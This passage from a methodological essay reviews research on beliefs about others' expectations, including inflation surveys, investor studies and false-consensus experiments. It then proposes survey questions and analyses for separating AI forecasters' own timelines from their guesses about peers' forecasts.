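The model with long-run priors has six unknowns, not counting how closely companies match each other's prices, which the researchers estimated separately. The survey's measures of disagreement and uncertainty provide only four equations. The experiment adds more equations but also more unknowns, because nobody knows how precise managers thought the information was.

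The researchers used an earlier survey of New Zealand companies, which had asked for both one-year and five-year inflation forecasts, to estimate the weight (ω) of the long-run prior in the one-year forecast. Using the five-year forecast as a stand-in for the prior, they estimated ω at 0.79. They could not estimate ω′ in a similar way because neither survey had asked managers what they thought others expected in the long run, and the 2017–18 survey had not asked for managers' own long-run expectations either.

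A rough calculation from the published figures shows why these questions are hard to do without. In the model, any disagreement beyond uncertainty comes from priors. This excess variance is 3.06² − 1.11², or 8.1, for own forecasts and 2.43² − 0.89², or 5.1, for guesses about others. With the borrowed ω of 0.79, these two figures imply an ω′ of about 0.77, which would be a large weight on managers' own priors.

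But the same numbers conflict with another survey result. If managers' priors cause both excesses, the two answers should have a correlation of at least 0.87, whereas the observed correlation was only 0.68. Random reporting errors would lower the correlation, but they would also account for part of each excess, which could change the estimate of ω′. Overconfidence could also account for part of the excess. So 0.77 is not a usable estimate, and the model's "yes" for imperfect correlation means only that it allows a correlation below 1.

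### Investors and laboratory subjects

*Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings* (Gorodnichenko and Yin, 2024) surveyed 2,151 American stock market investors in November 2023 and again in February 2024. Investors' own expectations explained 30% of the variation in what they thought others expected. The link was stronger among the New Zealand managers, whose own expectations explained 46% of the variation (a correlation of 0.68).

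Investors whose portfolios had recently done badly, or who felt unsure about the market, tended to think that others were more optimistic than they were. A person's experience can therefore affect the gap between their own expectations and those they attribute to their peers, separately from any effect on their long-run prior.

Gorodnichenko and Yin also gave randomly chosen investors information about past earnings growth or about other investors' expectations, and checked their portfolios three months later. Investors who came to expect higher returns themselves held more in risky assets, while those who came to think that others expected higher returns held less. In the paper's model, when others are optimistic, the price is already high, so buying is less attractive. Because the two beliefs had opposite effects, the survey must have measured two distinct beliefs rather than the investor's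 own forecast twice.

These effects were larger when the researchers analysed both beliefs together. When they analysed each belief alone, a 10% higher own expectation raised risky holdings by 8.9 percentage points, and a 10% higher expectation attributed to others lowered them by 7.4 points. When they included both, the increase was 25.1 points and the decrease was 19.8. News about other people's expectations also changes an investor's own forecast, so an analysis of one belief alone mixes two opposing effects. The same problem will arise in AI surveys where respondents are told what their peers expect.

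Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2025), in *Speculating on Higher-Order Beliefs*, use more than 20 years of investor confidence surveys that the economist Robert Shiller began. They find that beliefs about others give investors substantial reasons to trade against their own valuation of the market. For example, someone who thinks shares are overpriced may still buy because they expect others to push prices higher. In the model they built to match the surveys, such beliefs make the market overreact more and become more volatile.

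These surveys could not control what people believed at the start, but a laboratory experiment can. In *Higher-order learning*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2021) told 249 students in Mexico City that a computer had picked one of two urns with equal probability. One urn held two orange balls and one purple, and the other held two purple and one orange. Each group of three students saw 30 draws, with the ball returned to the urn each time. After every draw, one student reported the probability that the computer had picked the mostly orange urn, another guessed the first student's report, and the third guessed the second student's guess. They were paid for accuracy but never saw each other's answers.

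In some groups, all three students saw the same draws. Since they also started from the same known odds, perfect reasoners would have guessed each other's answers exactly. In other groups, each student saw separate draws. These students guessed more cautiously about each other, as they should have, since their partners might have seen different evidence. But students who saw the same draws were no more accurate about each other than students who saw separate ones. Over the 30 draws, accuracy did not improve in the groups with shared draws, and it got worse in the groups with separate draws.

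In an additional online version, subjects saw 300 draws, and their guesses were not significantly more accurate in the second half than in the first. Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute the failure to differences in how people revise their beliefs. Many people give too little weight to what they already knew, some react more strongly than others, and most seem to assume that their partners reason as they do. For the vast majority of online subjects, the typical difference between their own reported belief and their guess about a partner's was zero.

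People can thus misjudge each other for a long time even when they have the same prior and the same evidence. They seem to assume that others reason as they do, and researchers could easily mistake this in a survey for people projecting their long-run prior. Suppose Ruth and Henrik had the same prior, but Ruth reacted twice as strongly to each new AI model. If each expected others to react as they did, Ruth would guess earlier dates for their peers' forecasts than Henrik would.

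### From one-year inflation to AI timelines

Managers who forecast inflation know the recent rate and will see the result within about a year. In the New Zealand experiment, the latest rate influenced managers more than any other information. People forecasting when AI will be able to do most paid work have no equivalent, since it has not happened before, so they may rely more on their long-run priors.

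Past results also help people learn about each other. If a colleague's inflation forecasts are too high for ten years, others can infer that the colleague tends to expect high inflation. People who forecast AI can see how their peers revise their predicted dates, but not a series of errors on the same question. This makes peers' priors harder to detect and could increase the weight that forecasters reasonably give to their own.

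On the other hand, inflation in New Zealand was low and stable, so most managers had little reason to study it or to wonder what other managers expected. People who forecast AI professionally often read each other's arguments and may know the results of published surveys. They could therefore have much better evidence about the average prior than the managers had, which would reduce ω′. We cannot tell from the New Zealand answers which of these effects is stronger.

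The calculations are also harder to apply to forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. Managers' probabilities for inflation have a mean and a standard deviation, but if an AI forecaster assigns a 10% chance to the milestone never happening, the forecast has no mean date. The model's bell-shaped curves also suit inflation better than a date that cannot be in the past and may be centuries away.

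The New Zealand experiment followed managers for only three months. Coibion and colleagues report that in other studies, the effects of such information on inflation expectations had largely disappeared after six months. A similar experiment on AI timelines would need a later follow-up to show whether information about peers keeps forecasts closer together.

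## When expecting peers to agree is reasonable and when it is an error

New Zealand managers who expected higher inflation tended to think that other managers expected it too. Ross, Greene and House (1977) had found the same pattern in everyday choices four decades earlier and named it in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. People who make a choice or hold a view think it is more common than people on the other side think it is, even if they don't believe they are in the majority. For example, a tightrope walker knows that few people would do the same, but probably thinks it less unusual than other people do.

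In the first of four studies at Stanford, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. They estimated how many of their peers would take each option before saying what they would do themselves. In one story, a supermarket wants to use a shopper's filmed remarks in a television commercial. Students who would have signed the release thought 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who would have refused thought 57.3% would sign. The gap went the same way in all four stories and averaged 17 percentage points.

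The second study asked 80 students about their habits, traits and expectations. Students who answered differently also gave different estimates of their peers' answers, and the gaps were largest for expectations about politics and world events. Of all the answers, these are the closest to beliefs about other people's forecasts. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within ten years thought that 63.3% of college students shared that expectation, while students who did not expect it put the figure at 34.6%.

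In the last study, the researchers asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Each student decided whether to do it, then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

| Message on the board | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

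A 1985 review reported 115 tests of the false consensus effect. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives two reasons why researchers usually treated the effect as a mistake. First, if two groups give different average estimates of the same quantity, at least one average must be wrong. Second, one person's choice is a tiny sample, which that person should ignore when better information is available.

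### One's own choice as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that a sample of one is still a sample. Krueger and Clement explain his argument with an urn that holds blue and red chips in unknown proportions. If every mixture is equally likely, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50%. Someone who then draws a blue chip should raise the estimate to 67%, because a blue draw is more likely from a mostly blue urn. In general, after k blue chips in n draws, the best estimate is

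(k + 1)/(n + 2)

A person's own choice is like a single draw. A student who would wear the board, and who knows nothing else about other students, should estimate that 67% would wear it. A student who would refuse should estimate 33%. At least one of them is wrong, but neither has reasoned badly. Their estimates differ by 33 points only because each student's own choice gave them different evidence.

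Most of the Stanford gaps are smaller than 33 points. The four stories averaged 17 and the Supreme Court question produced 29, while the "Repent" board produced 40. But 33 points is the right standard only for people who start out knowing nothing about their peers. If a student had already watched four classmates agree and four refuse, the student's own choice should make a difference of only 9 points. Nobody recorded what the Stanford students already knew about each other, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they gave their own choices too much weight.

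### How much weight a forecaster's own prior deserves

The same reasoning gives a standard for ω′, the weight a forecaster gives their own prior when guessing the average prior of their peers. Henrik, whose own prior is 2060, has two pieces of evidence about that average. His impression of the field, ς, misses it by an error with variance V_ς. His own prior misses it too, by an amount that depends on how widely priors vary in his field, V_μ. Suppose he knows nothing else about the average, and the two misses are unrelated. The best guess then weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which gives his own prior a weight of

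reasonable ω′ = V_ς/(V_ς + V_μ)

If impressions of the field are typically off by 5 years and priors have a standard deviation of 10 years, the weight is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. Only weight above 0.2 is projection. Henrik's impression was that the field leans towards 2040, so he should have guessed 2044. He guessed 2048, which makes four of those years projection. (The weight of 0.1 used for him earlier would be right if his impression's typical error were a third of the spread of priors.)

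An impression can also be compared with a random sample of colleagues whose priors Henrik knows exactly. Priors have a standard deviation of 10 years throughout the table.

| Typical error of the impression | Equivalent sample of colleagues | Reasonable ω′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25 | 0.04 |
| 5 years | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 years | Less than 1 | 0.8 |

Henrik knows the priors of five people in the sample, himself and four colleagues, so he should count his own as one fifth of the evidence. A weight of 0.8 on one's own prior is correct for somebody who has almost no idea what the field thinks, even though it looks extremely self-centred.

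Coibion and colleagues use a formula of the same form, but with a free constant, γ′², in place of V_μ, the variance of priors. Their managers therefore weigh their own priors correctly if γ′² equals V_μ, and they project if it is smaller.

Henrik's own prior would deserve less weight if he also had a published survey of the field's long-run assumptions, because the survey would be further evidence about the average. It would also deserve less if he mostly talks to people who think as he does, because his impression of the field and his own prior then tend to err in the same direction. If his impression has an error of 5 years, his prior has an error of 10, and the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the reasonable weight on his prior falls from 0.2 to zero, because it adds nothing to what he has heard from people like himself. If the correlation were higher, he ought to move his guess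 away from his own prior. A forecaster in a like-minded circle can therefore be projecting even when they give their own prior only a small weight.

### Experiments that looked for excess weight

Krueger and Clement asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry". The students then estimated how many people in the general adult population would agree. The test's manual gave the true percentages, so the researchers could calculate each student's errors. A student who makes reasonable use of their own answers will sometimes be wrong, but the errors should not be biased towards those answers. The researchers correlated each student's errors with their agreement, and called a positive correlation a "truly false" consensus effect.

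The correlation averaged 0.16, so the students leaned slightly too far towards their own views. Warning some of them about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after every estimate. Part of the bias may come from the choice of population, because the students may not have realised how unusual their views were. For the one statement where the paper gives both figures, 61% of the students agreed but only 47% of the national sample did.

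Generalising from their own answers nevertheless gave the students what little accuracy they had. The correlation between estimated and true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to about zero when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

A second experiment compared how much students' estimates depended on their own answer and on someone else's. Ninety-seven students saw one statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and learned whether another person, supposedly picked at random, agreed with it. The two answers should count about equally, since each comes from one person. But the students' own answers moved their final estimates by 21 points, while the other person's answer moved them by less than 10. When the students guessed the other person's estimate, they expected that person to generalise from his or her own answer about as strongly as they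 had from theirs. They seem to have recognised the tendency in others without correcting for it in their own estimates.

In a third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study. They estimated how many people had agreed to wear the board, then revised the figure as they imagined meeting one, three, and then twenty participants who had all agreed. Students who would have worn the board started about 20 points higher than those who would not, a gap well within Dawes's 33 points. After twenty unanimous participants, the gap should have shrunk to about 4.5 points, but it was still 15. It was reasonable before the students had any evidence, and became excessive because it hardly shrank as evidence arrived. However, the students may have been slow to use evidence of any kind. Another group, who estimated the percentage of blue chips in an urn after twenty blue draws, said 84% when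 the rule gives 95%.

Participants in these experiments earned no money for accuracy, and the researchers invented the "randomly chosen" person in the second one. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, used real choices and paid for good estimates. Groups of sixteen made simple decisions, such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10% interest. In half the rounds, participants saw the choices of four randomly selected people before estimating those of the other eleven. They gave their own choice less weight than the choices they saw, which is the opposite of projection.

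In their next experiment, Engelmann and Strobel changed how easily people could get the information. They reported it first in a working paper, *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), and later in *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012). In Bonn, 128 students played in groups of four. Each started with €10 and decided whether to call a lottery. For every lottery called, each member of the group paid €2 and one member, picked at random, won €10. The students then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had called a lottery, and earned €15 if they were exactly right.

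Some students were told how many lotteries their group had called. Others saw only their own payout, but could work out the number from its last digit, since 8 meant one lottery, 6 meant two, 4 meant three and 2 meant four. In both versions, everyone in a group had the same evidence about the same four choices, including their own. Those who had called a lottery should therefore have made the same estimates, on average, as those who had not. The table counts the groups whose members had made different choices.

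| How students learned their group's choices | Groups | Lottery callers gave higher estimates | Lottery callers gave lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 9 | 1 | 7 (and one tie) |
| Through their payout | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both versions offered the same €15, so payment alone did not remove the bias. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that most of the students who saw only a payout never thought of using it. Eleven of these 48 reported using the number of lotteries in their group, and ten of them had worked it out correctly. Students who saw only a payout spent an average of 59 seconds on their estimates, compared with 77 for those who learned the choices directly, although they had a sum to work out. On this account, people rely on themselves because they overlook other evidence, not because they consider themselves special. But students who learned the choices directly did not guess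 better overall. Six of the 48 were exactly right, compared with ten of the 48 who saw only a payout, possibly because the first group relied too much on three other people.

AI forecasters have both kinds of evidence. A published survey average resembles the direct version, but surveys usually report dates. Forecasters have to infer a colleague's long-run prior from articles and arguments, much as the students had to infer choices from a payout. If the Bonn result also holds for forecasters, projection should be more common for priors than for published dates. No experiment described here tests that, and a choice about a €2 lottery is very different from a considered view of where AI is heading.

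Another way to rule out the innocent explanation is to put people in different states on purpose. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) had some people do a few rounds of a tedious task and others do many, then asked how much more they were willing to do. A separate group, who also worked on the task, predicted the answers. The predictors projected their own current feelings about the work onto the others, even though it was plain from the experiment that the others were in a different state.

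### Projecting information instead of priors

Standard economic theory assumes that people draw the correct inference from their own characteristics. Several behavioural theories assume instead that people infer too much (Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff, 2020). One of these, *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012), models people who exaggerate how much of their information others share. In a typical case, an evaluator who knows how an expert's decision turned out overestimates what the expert could have known at the time, and so underrates the expert.

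In an experiment by Madarász, Danz and Wang, reported in *The Biases of Others*, participants tended to think that others had the same information as they did, but they also expected others to make that mistake about them. Their earlier version of the study, *Biases of Others* (2014), reported that better-informed participants expected less-informed ones to act as if they knew more than they did. The less-informed participants anticipated this, as shown by both the payment scheme they chose and their guesses about the others' beliefs.

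Projecting information and projecting a prior can push the same person's guess in opposite directions. Ines, the forecaster at an AI company, has a prior of 2060 and internal experiments that point to 2034. With an ω′ of 0.5, she guessed her peers' average forecast was 2045.5. If she wrongly assumed they had all seen her experiments, her guess would move nine months earlier, to 2044.75. If she wrongly assumed they all shared her prior, it would move almost four years later, to 2049.25. Because these errors partly offset each other, someone who made both might look more accurate than someone who made only one.

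The remedies also differ. If the company published the experiments, Ines would be roughly right to assume that everyone knew about them. But her peers would still not share her prior, and to correct the mistake of thinking they do, she would need to learn what they assume about the long run.

### Why the slope cannot identify projection

The most obvious test for projection is to plot people's guesses about their peers against their own forecasts and measure the slope. The simplified model, in which forecasts do not affect the outcome, shows what that slope contains. (The derivation does not come from Coibion and colleagues. It applies ordinary regression algebra to the simplified version of their model.)

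Two things make forecasts differ in the model, priors and private signals. Priors contribute a variance of A and private signals a variance of B:

A = ω²V_μ

B = (1 − ω)²δ²V_x

Here V_x is the variance of the errors in private signals. When a forecaster's prior moves their own forecast by one year, it moves their guess about peers by ω′ years. When their private signal moves their own forecast by one year, it moves the guess by δ years. The slope of the line is the average of the two, weighted by how much each source contributes:

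slope = (ω′A + δB)/(A + B)

In the model, errors in people's impressions of the field are unrelated to their own forecasts, so these errors scatter the points around the line but do not change its slope.

Suppose ω and δ are both 0.5, and priors and private signals each have a standard deviation of 10 years. Then A is 25 and B is 6.25. If ω′ is 0.8, the slope is (20 + 3.125)/31.25, or 0.74. If everyone instead has the same prior and knows it, A is zero and the slope is δ. A survey would then also find a slope of 0.74 if δ were 0.74, which happens when private signals are typically off by 10 years and the public signal by about 17.

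| | ω′ | δ | Slope | Reasonable ω′ | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors differ, impressions off by 5 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Priors differ, impressions off by 20 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.8 | None |
| Everyone has the same prior | n/a | 0.74 | 0.74 | n/a | None |

The first two rows have the same slope and the same ω′, so even a perfect measurement of ω′ would not distinguish projection from a reasonable expectation. A researcher also has to know how good people's evidence about their peers is. The correlation between the two answers varies across the three rows (0.98, 0.89 and 1), but careless answers lower it too, and in this example it is higher with projection than in the second row, where the same weight is reasonable. The managers' slope of 0.66 has the same range of possible explanations.

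Information projection also makes the line steeper. If ω′ were at its reasonable value of 0.2 in the first row, the slope would be 0.26. If all forecasters also assumed that their peers had seen the same private evidence as they had, the slope would rise to 0.36, even if nobody projected a prior.

Different readings of a question can have a similar effect. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger gaps on questions that left people more room to interpret the options. If Ruth takes "most paid work" to mean office jobs and Henrik includes plumbing and nursing, she will give an earlier date than he does. If each assumes that everyone else reads the question as they do, she will also expect earlier dates from others than he will.

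People's beliefs about their peers may even shape their own views. Gauthier (2010), in *The false consensus effect*, changed what people believed about others' attitudes and found that their own attitudes changed in response. When she followed people over time, she again found that beliefs about others affected their own attitudes, but found no evidence of the reverse. An AI forecaster who privately leans towards 2055, but thinks the field expects 2040, might report 2048 to avoid looking out of touch. If enough people did this, the line would slope upwards even if nobody had projected their own prior onto their peers.

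## Survey questions that separate own forecasts from beliefs about peers

Coibion and colleagues could not estimate ω′, the weight that managers gave their own priors when guessing other managers' priors, because their survey had no questions about the long run. A survey of AI forecasters can include them from the start. The design here has four main questions about one milestone, and respondents answer each with a percentage.

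| | Respondent's own view | Guess about the other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | Chance that AI reaches the milestone | Median of their answers for 2030 |
| By the end of 2050 | Chance that AI reaches the milestone | Median of their answers for 2050 |

The estimate of ω′ comes from the 2050 row. The rest of the design helps rule out other reasons a person's two answers in that row might be similar.

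### The milestone and the format

"Most paid work" is too vague a milestone, because people interpret it differently. An outsider should be able to check whether AI has reached the milestone. For example, a named panel could judge whether AI systems can complete 90% of a published list of 500 paid tasks, without help, as well and as cheaply as qualified workers. But with a milestone this precise, some experts will think the list misses what matters, and others will forecast when a company will train a model for those tasks. Organisers can test whether respondents are forecasting the same thing by asking them whether a borderline case counts, such as a system whose work a person has to check.

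Managers' answers about inflation seem to depend less on wording than households' answers do, according to earlier work that Coibion and colleagues cite. AI researchers' answers depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform people at every task. The gap surprised the survey's organisers because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and they could not explain it.

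Forecasts also depend on whether a question asks for the chance that AI reaches the milestone by a given year (fixed-year) or the year by which that chance reaches a given level, such as 50% (fixed-probability). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the 2023 survey, each respondent got one format at random and kept it throughout, to reduce confusion. Fixed-year questions have tended to produce later dates, though perhaps not for every milestone. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years for the same definition.

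If a survey asks for people's own forecasts in one format and their guesses about peers in another, the two answers could differ by ten years even for someone who thinks that everybody agrees with them. A less obvious error comes from combining respondents who answered in different formats. Suppose that half the respondents get each format, and that one format makes both their own forecasts and their guesses about others 12 years later than the other format does. Within each half, forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 years, and guesses rise by 0.2 years for each year that forecasts rise. If analysts combine the two halves, this slope roughly doubles to 0.41, because one format makes both answers later. They can avoid this by calculating the slope separately for each format.

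Fixed-year questions are the better choice here. Someone who thinks that AI may never reach the milestone can give a probability below 100% for every year. The answers also need less processing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. In his preferred summary, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, although no expert answered a question about either year. With fixed-year questions, the organisers of a new survey can compare the answers for 2030 and 2050 directly. If respondents have the patience, asking about a few more years would show more of each person's distribution.

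The drawback is that respondents may take the chosen years as a hint about when AI is likely to reach the milestone. In a large survey, the organisers can give a random half of respondents slightly different years, such as 2032 and 2055. If the chance given for 2032 is lower than the chance given for 2030, the choice of years is influencing the answers.

### Whose answers, and which number

"AI experts" may mean engineers to one respondent and professors to another. Even when a question specifies a representative group, as the managers' question did, respondents may think of companies like their own. It is safer to ask about the other people taking the same survey and to describe who they are. If respondents' guesses are closer to the median for their own kind of workplace than to the overall median, they probably had the wrong group in mind.

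Respondents also need to know which number to guess. A few extreme answers hardly affect the median, which has half of the others' answers above it and half below. The model of ω′ uses averages, so the organisers should check that the mean and median of people's own answers are close.

A follow-up question can then ask for a range that the respondent is 80% sure contains the median. This avoids the ambiguity in the managers' question. Someone who thinks their peers all agree, but doesn't know what they agree on, should give a wide range.

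A "don't know" option is also useful. When Coibion and colleagues offered one to some managers in 2020, 234 of them gave an inflation forecast but only 218 guessed what other managers expected. Among managers without the option, 950 answered each question. Some of those 950 probably had no view about their peers and may have based a guess on their own forecast.

### The near date and the long run

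The 2050 questions provide the two long-run answers that the inflation study lacked. A respondent's own answer for 2050 is a proxy for their prior, and their guess about the median answer is a proxy for their guess about the average prior.

This works only if current events have little effect on the long-run answers. That assumption is harder to defend for AI than for inflation, because an impressive new model may change what people expect for 2050. If the organisers repeat the survey after such a release and the 2050 answers have moved as much as the 2030 answers, the 2050 answers are a poor proxy for priors.

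Answers can also cluster near 100%. Someone who expects the milestone in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2035 might both give a 97% chance of reaching it by 2050, which would hide the difference between their priors. The organisers would then need to ask about a harder milestone or an earlier year.

The 2030 questions are still useful because private evidence, such as Ines's experiments at her company, should matter more for the nearer date. The 2030 slope therefore mixes ω′ with δ, the rate at which private evidence carries over into guesses about peers. A steeper slope for 2050 than for 2030 would suggest that people more readily assume their peers share their long-run assumptions than that their peers share their private evidence.

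### Order, payment and prior knowledge

Respondents who give their own forecast first may keep that number in mind and guess something close to it for their peers. If they guess about their peers first, they may move their own forecast towards that guess. Either effect would make the slope steeper, so the organisers should randomise the order and compare the slopes.

The test of question order by Coibion and colleagues is less reassuring than it looks. They compared the averages and spreads of managers' answers but did not report whether the order changed the slope or correlation between managers' own forecasts and their guesses about peers. Their table also gives uncertainty figures that are identical to three decimal places for the two kinds of answer, which looks like a copying error.

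Paying for accuracy gives respondents a reason to use what they know about the field. The organisers will know the true median as soon as the survey closes, so they could pay each person $20 minus 50 cents for every percentage point of error. Under this rule, people do best by giving the middle of the range they consider possible. Engelmann and Strobel instead paid €15 only for an exactly correct answer, which rewards people for naming the most likely number. Payment also encourages people to look up published surveys. If many guesses match a published figure exactly, and those respondents took longer to answer, they probably looked it up.

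The organisers cannot pay for accuracy about 2050 in the same way. Few people will think harder today to win $20 in 2051, and the value of the money may depend on the outcome. Someone who expects advanced AI to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, has little reason to want a prize that arrives only if AI reaches the milestone. The 2030 forecasts are easier to reward, since the organisers could pay in early 2031. The next section covers schemes that score distant forecasts against other people's forecasts.

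After the main questions, the survey should ask which published surveys respondents have read and what results they remember. Asking earlier would remind them of those results. People who know the results should rely less on their own priors when guessing what their peers expect. Some will claim to have read surveys that they haven't, and the organisers can estimate how many by including an invented title among the real ones. If respondents who claim to know the results guess their peers' forecasts no better than the rest, the question is not measuring useful knowledge.

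### Giving some respondents information

The organisers then randomly assign the respondents to three groups. One group sees the median of their peers' own forecasts for 2030, another sees the median guess about those forecasts, and the control group sees neither. Everyone then answers the four main questions again.

Respondents see only the 2030 figures because anyone who saw the median for 2050 could repeat it. The second guess about 2030 checks whether respondents were paying attention. Someone who has just read that their peers' median forecast is 30%, but still guesses 50%, either missed the figure or doesn't believe it. The second guess about 2050 shows whether respondents used the 2030 figures to reconsider what their peers assume about the long run.

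Showing one group the median guess repeats the most surprising part of the inflation experiment. Asking respondents what the figure meant would help test whether they mistake it for an authoritative forecast. If only respondents who misread it change their answers, the change is not evidence about priors.

Both rounds should use the same format. Coibion and colleagues switched formats to avoid annoying managers with repetition, and the switch lowered the weights they measured on earlier forecasts. When they used single-number forecasts made before and after managers saw the information, the weights were 0.63 for managers who saw the average forecast and 0.12 for those who saw the average guess. Repeating four percentages should annoy people less than repeating two sets of 16 probabilities.

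All three groups should also answer during the same weeks. The inflation researchers interviewed their control group first. In an AI survey run that way, the effect of a major model release between the interviews could be mistaken for an effect of the information. A pilot survey can supply the figures to show respondents, as long as respondents know whose answers they are seeing.

A larger survey could add a fourth group, who see the 2050 answers of four randomly chosen respondents before guessing the median again. Each person's own answer would then be one of at least five they know, so it should get a weight of at most 0.2 in the new guess. A weight well above that would be evidence of projection, even without an estimate of how much respondents already knew.

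### A worked estimate

The table shows hypothetical answers from six people in a large survey, given before anyone received information. The true median for the whole survey is 70%.

| Respondent | Own chance for 2050 | Guess about the median |
|---|---|---|
| Henrik | 50% | 56% |
| Amira | 60% | 66% |
| Jonas | 70% | 74% |
| Mei | 70% | 68% |
| Pavel | 80% | 74% |
| Ruth | 90% | 82% |

The best-fitting line through these answers has a slope of 0.6. If the model is right, that is the own-prior weight, ω′.

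To find out how much of this weight is reasonable, the analysts need two variances. The first is the variance of people's own answers, V_μ, which is 200 here (a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points). The second is V_ς, the variance of the errors in their impressions of the field. Nobody can observe those impressions, but they are the only reason in the model why guesses do not fall exactly on the line. The variance around the line is 8. Each impression has a weight of 1 − ω′, or 0.4, in the guess, so

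V_ς = 8/0.4² = 50

reasonable ω′ = V_ς/(V_ς + V_μ) = 50/(50 + 200) = 0.2

excess weight = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

Henrik's guess of 56% implies that his impression of the field was 65%, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 65 = 56. With a weight of 0.2 on his own view, he would have guessed 62%, so six points of his error come from projection. Ruth's impression of 70% was correct, but she guessed 82% when she should have guessed 74%.

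The calculation attributes all of the variance around the line to respondents not knowing what their peers expect. If careless answers caused half of it, V_ς would be 25, the reasonable weight would fall to 0.11 and the excess would rise to 0.49. Asking some respondents to repeat a guess later in the survey helps measure carelessness, although they may remember their first answer.

An error that everyone shares, for example because they all read the same outdated survey, would move the average guess away from the true median without changing the variance around the line. Here the guesses average 70%, which matches the true median.

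The most serious problem is that like-minded colleagues can also make the slope steeper. Suppose a respondent whose own answer is ten points higher also has an impression of the field five points higher. An ω′ of only 0.2 would then produce the same slope of 0.6, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The six pairs of answers cannot separate this effect from a heavy weight on one's own prior.

### What a sample of 60 can detect

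With six respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.35 to 0.85. With 60 respondents and equally little scatter in their answers, the margin of error would be about 0.05 either way. Real answers will be more scattered. If they were as scattered as the managers' answers about inflation, the margin would be about 0.15, and a survey of 60 experts could distinguish a slope of 0.6 from one of 0.2, but not from one of 0.5.

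Messy answers also make the reasonable weight harder to estimate. The same calculation for the managers' one-year forecasts gives a slope of 0.54 and a reasonable weight of 0.62, which would mean no projection. But if much of the scatter came from careless answers, the reasonable weight would be lower and there could be a good deal of projection. A larger sample would not settle this, because it would not show what the scatter represents.

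Comparing groups requires more people. With 30 company researchers and 30 academics, the two slopes would have to differ by about 0.4 for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The information experiment would have only 20 people in each group. That is probably enough to detect a gap as wide as the managers' (weights of 0.50 and 0.09), but a gap half as wide would show up only about a third of the time. These rough estimates are based on the inflation study's published margins of error and assume that its four information groups were equally large.

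Testing whether question order affects answers would also be difficult. If answers varied as much as in the worked example, 30 people per order would be enough to reliably detect only a difference in average answers of about ten points or more. Real experts' answers may vary much more. According to Adamczewski, the middle half of the surveyed researchers gave chances between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048, a range about three times as wide as in the example. A spread that wide would make order effects harder to detect, though it would make the slope easier to measure.

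A small survey should therefore ask everyone the four main questions in the same format. AI Impacts sent most of its questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it could ask more questions. That works with thousands of respondents, but with 60 it would leave only 3 to 30 people per question. The organisers could also drop the group that sees the median guess and compare 30 people who see the median forecast with 30 who see nothing.

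### Checking someone else's survey

Even a sound survey can mislead if the published summary does not match its questions. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and a "slow" one a 28% chance. The question asked about the panel's later judgement. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this wording is especially important because the answers were presented as probabilities. A related criticism was that even the slowest scenario made AI a useful assistant, so respondents who expected progress to stall had no suitable option. By limiting the options like this, organisers can build their own forecasts into a survey.

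| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Could an outsider tell whether AI had reached the milestone? | Respondents disagree about borderline cases |
| Did respondents know whose answers to guess, and which statistic? | The question mentions only "experts" or "the field" |
| Did the questions about oneself and about others match? | One asks for a year and the other for a chance |
| Did the analysts separate different question formats? | They report one slope for everybody |
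| Did the survey ask about the long run, for oneself and for others? | A claim about priors rests on a single pair of answers |
| Did the order of the questions vary at random? | Own forecasts always come first |
| Did respondents earn more for better guesses about peers? | Everyone receives the same fee |
| Did the organisers ask what respondents knew about earlier surveys? | Many guesses match a published figure, and nobody explains why |
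| Did the analysts estimate how much weight on one's own prior was reasonable? | They treat any positive slope as bias |
| Did the control group answer in the same weeks and format as the others? | A major AI release came between the interviews |
| Is the sample large enough for the claim? | The report compares slopes between groups of 20 or 30 people |
| Does the summary match the wording of the question? | It presents guesses about other people's judgements as forecasts about AI |

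## Methods that mix the two kinds of belief

Paired questions record a person's own forecast separately from their guess about peers. Other researchers collect guesses about peers to improve a group's forecasts. Their methods often work well for that, but researchers need extra assumptions to infer from the answers what each person believes or whether anyone is projecting.

### Reciprocal scoring

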